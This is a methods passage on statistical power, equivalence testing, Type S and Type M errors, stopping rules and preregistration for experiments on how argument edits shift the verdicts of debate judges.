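The R package simr automates much of this for models fitted with lme4. In *SIMR*, Green and MacLeod describe its tools for calculating power for a given model and design, and for producing power curves across sample sizes. According to its manual, *Power Analysis for Generalised Linear Mixed Models by Simulation*, the package covers generalised linear mixed models, which include the logistic model for verdicts. An analyst without pilot data can supply assumed parameters with `makeGlmer`, estimate power with `powerSim`, and vary the number of arguments in the sample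 with `powerCurve`.

The package is most convenient for testing a single coefficient, such as the slope. For a root-mean-square shift or an upper limit on the largest shift, it is better to write the loop directly. If one fit takes 30 seconds, 1,000 runs take over eight hours on one processor, so it makes sense to narrow the options with the formulas first.

### Showing that judges are stable

A non-significant result doesn't show that judges are stable. Suppose an edit moves the verdict probability from 50% to 60%, and a study collects 20 verdicts per version. Its power is about 10%, so it will miss the shift about nine times in ten. Researchers often misread such a result as "no effect". In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found that phrase in 108 articles in one psychology journal, almost all of which based it on a non-significant test.

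No study can show that a shift is exactly zero, since any finite sample leaves uncertainty. Researchers can instead test whether the shift is smaller than the smallest one that matters in practice, an approach Lakens traces to Hodges and Lehmann (1954) in *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*. In an *equivalence test*, the researcher fixes a margin in advance and runs two one-sided tests, one to reject shifts above the margin and one to reject shifts below minus the margin. The result supports stability only if both tests reject. With 5% tests, both reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies inside the margin.

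If the true shift is zero, the number of verdicts per version for 80% power is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² · [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / margin².

The 1.282 replaces 0.842 because the study can fail on either side. At p = q = 0.5 and a margin of 5 points, n is about 1,710. This agrees with Lakens's table, where a margin of 0.1 standard deviations takes 1,713 observations per group. (A yes-or-no verdict at 50% has a standard deviation of 0.5, so 0.1 of it is 5 points.)

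A study with 400 verdicts per version and an observed shift of 1 point would have a 90% interval from −4.8 to +6.8 points. The shift isn't statistically significant, but the interval extends past the margin, so the result is inconclusive. A study with 10,000 verdicts per version and an observed shift of 2 points would have an interval from 0.8 to 3.2 points. That shift is significant but small enough to count as stable.

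Even a small true shift makes equivalence harder to show. If the edit moves the verdict by 2 points, the true shift is only 3 points from the margin, and n rises to about 3,430. The R function `power_twoprop`, described in R Documentation's *TOST Power for Tests of Two Proportions*, handles this kind of calculation. The formula in Zarathu's online calculator uses the larger constant of 1.282 even when the true shift isn't zero, so it would give about 4,750 here, more than necessary.

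When researchers have no other basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. This would be a mistake in a debate study. With 100 verdicts per version, the margin would be 0.414 standard deviations, or about 21 points, and a judge could pass the test while being far too unstable for any debate protocol. Researchers should instead base the margin on the tolerance of the system that will use the verdicts. If they can't afford a study large enough to test that margin, they should say so in the paper.

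For neutral rewordings, an equivalence test on the mean shift is not enough, since opposite shifts cancel. The analyst also has to show that the spread is below a limit. This reverses the test for detecting a spread, so the formula becomes

N = 2 · [1.645 · (s² + τ²) + 0.842 · s²]² / τ⁴,

where τ is now the limit. If the true spread is zero, ruling out a spread of 5 points takes about 88 edits at 100 verdicts per version. Even then, a few edits could have much larger shifts, so a claim about the worst edits still requires the methods in the section on sensitivity bounds.

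*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* applies paired comparisons, a null test and equivalence tests to AI models. It estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions, because paraphrases of the same question are not independent. It adapts an earlier method by Kaplan, who ran the null test on two samples from the same model, included changes with known effects, and fixed the equivalence bounds in advance. An experiment on debate judges could copy Kaplan's checks, with null edits in place of the two samples and an inserted "not" as the change with a known effect.

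### Exaggerated and wrong-sign estimates

Low power also makes the significant results misleading. Suppose an edit raises the verdict probability by 2 points and a study collects 100 verdicts per version. The standard error is 7.1 points, so an estimate has to exceed 13.9 points in either direction to be significant. The study has 6% power. Significant estimates average about 17 points in size, more than eight times the true shift, and 21% of them have the wrong sign.

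Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call these *Type M* (magnitude) and *Type S* (sign) errors. One example is a published finding that women's voting preferences differed by 17 percentage points between phases of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. Gelman and Carlin considered 2 points a generous guess at the true difference, since polls had moved by only 7 points over the whole 2012 campaign. If the true difference were 2 points, a study like this would have 6% power, and a significant result would have the wrong sign 24% of the time and overstate the difference by a factor of 9.7 on average.

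For a true effect D and a standard error s, with D positive and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, the calculation is

- power = Φ(D/s − 1.96) + Φ(−D/s − 1.96)
- Type S error rate = Φ(−D/s − 1.96) / power.

The *exaggeration ratio* is the average absolute size of the significant estimates divided by D. The R function `retrodesign`, printed in their paper, estimates it by simulation. At 80% power, D is 2.8 times s, significant estimates almost never have the wrong sign, and the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%, and wrong signs when it is below about 10%.

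The power calculation depends on the value of D, which Gelman and Carlin argue should come from outside the study. Small pilot studies are a poor source because those that look promising have often overestimated the effect. If the pilot estimate is a shift of 10 points but the true shift is 2, a main study with 385 verdicts per version has about 9% power. Pilots are more useful for measuring disagreement on null edits, the time each reading takes, and the share of edits that readers reject.

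There is some dispute about how useful these calculations are. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, writes that he wouldn't typically use them, because he doesn't want to summarise results by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, contrasts that remark with the original paper's recommendation to do the calculations before and after collecting data. He also quotes Gelman as saying that the calculations' value is mainly rhetorical.

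Calculating both errors adds little when planning a study, because they depend on the same two numbers as power, and a study designed for 80% power at a realistic effect size already avoids them. The calculation is more informative when a reader has to judge a surprising result from a small study. If a study with 100 verdicts per version reports that replacing one word with a synonym shifted verdicts by 17 points, the calculation shows why a true shift of 2 points remains plausible.

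The analyst can estimate both errors from a simulation of the hierarchical model without extra runs. In step 5, the analyst records the sign and size of every significant estimate and compares them with the true value. *Type M and Type S errors* (Chalmers, 2025) shows how to set up such simulations in R.

### When to stop collecting verdicts

List and colleagues warn that recruiting more judges after a study ends with a p-value of 6% raises the false-positive rate, because the researcher would have stopped if the p-value had reached 5%. An analyst who tests at the 5% level halfway through and again at the end, stopping at the first significant result, has a false-positive rate of 8.3%. With five equally spaced tests, the rate is about 14%.

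Researchers who want to look at the results early can use stricter thresholds. For one look halfway and one at the end, Pocock's method requires a p-value below 2.9% each time. The O'Brien–Fleming method requires one below 0.5% at the halfway point and 4.8% at the end, so the final test is almost as powerful as it would be without the early look. Both methods require researchers to fix the number and timing of the looks in advance.

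The researcher can also stop collecting data when the standard error of the main quantity reaches a chosen value. When verdict probabilities are near one half, the standard error of a shift hardly depends on the size of the shift, so this rule does little to favour significant results. Another option is to update the sample size during the study using only the null edits and the overall share of yes verdicts, without comparing edited versions with their originals.

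### What to preregister

A preregistration is a dated, public plan that the researcher files before collecting data. For a study of argument edits, it should answer these questions:

1. What is the main quantity, in units of verdict probability, and over which judges, arguments and edits does the study average it?
2. Where do the arguments come from, who or what writes the edits, and how does the researcher choose among them?
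3. How does the study measure edit size, and which version of any software does it use?
4. How do independent readers decide that an edit preserves the meaning, and will they finish before anyone sees a verdict?
5. How many judges, arguments, sizes and verdicts per version will there be, how many null edits, and how does the researcher assign texts to judges?
6. Which planning values led to that sample size, and what is the power at the low, middle and high values?
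7. What is the exact model formula, and in which order will the analyst drop terms if it doesn't converge?
8. If the study might claim stability, what is the margin, and which debate system or calculation does it come from?
9. When does data collection stop, and what happens if judges drop out or fail an attention check?
10. Which edits will get fresh verdicts after the main analysis, and how many?

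The simulation code should be included with the plan. Running the same code on the real verdicts leaves researchers fewer choices to make after they see the results, and others can rerun the simulation with different planning values.
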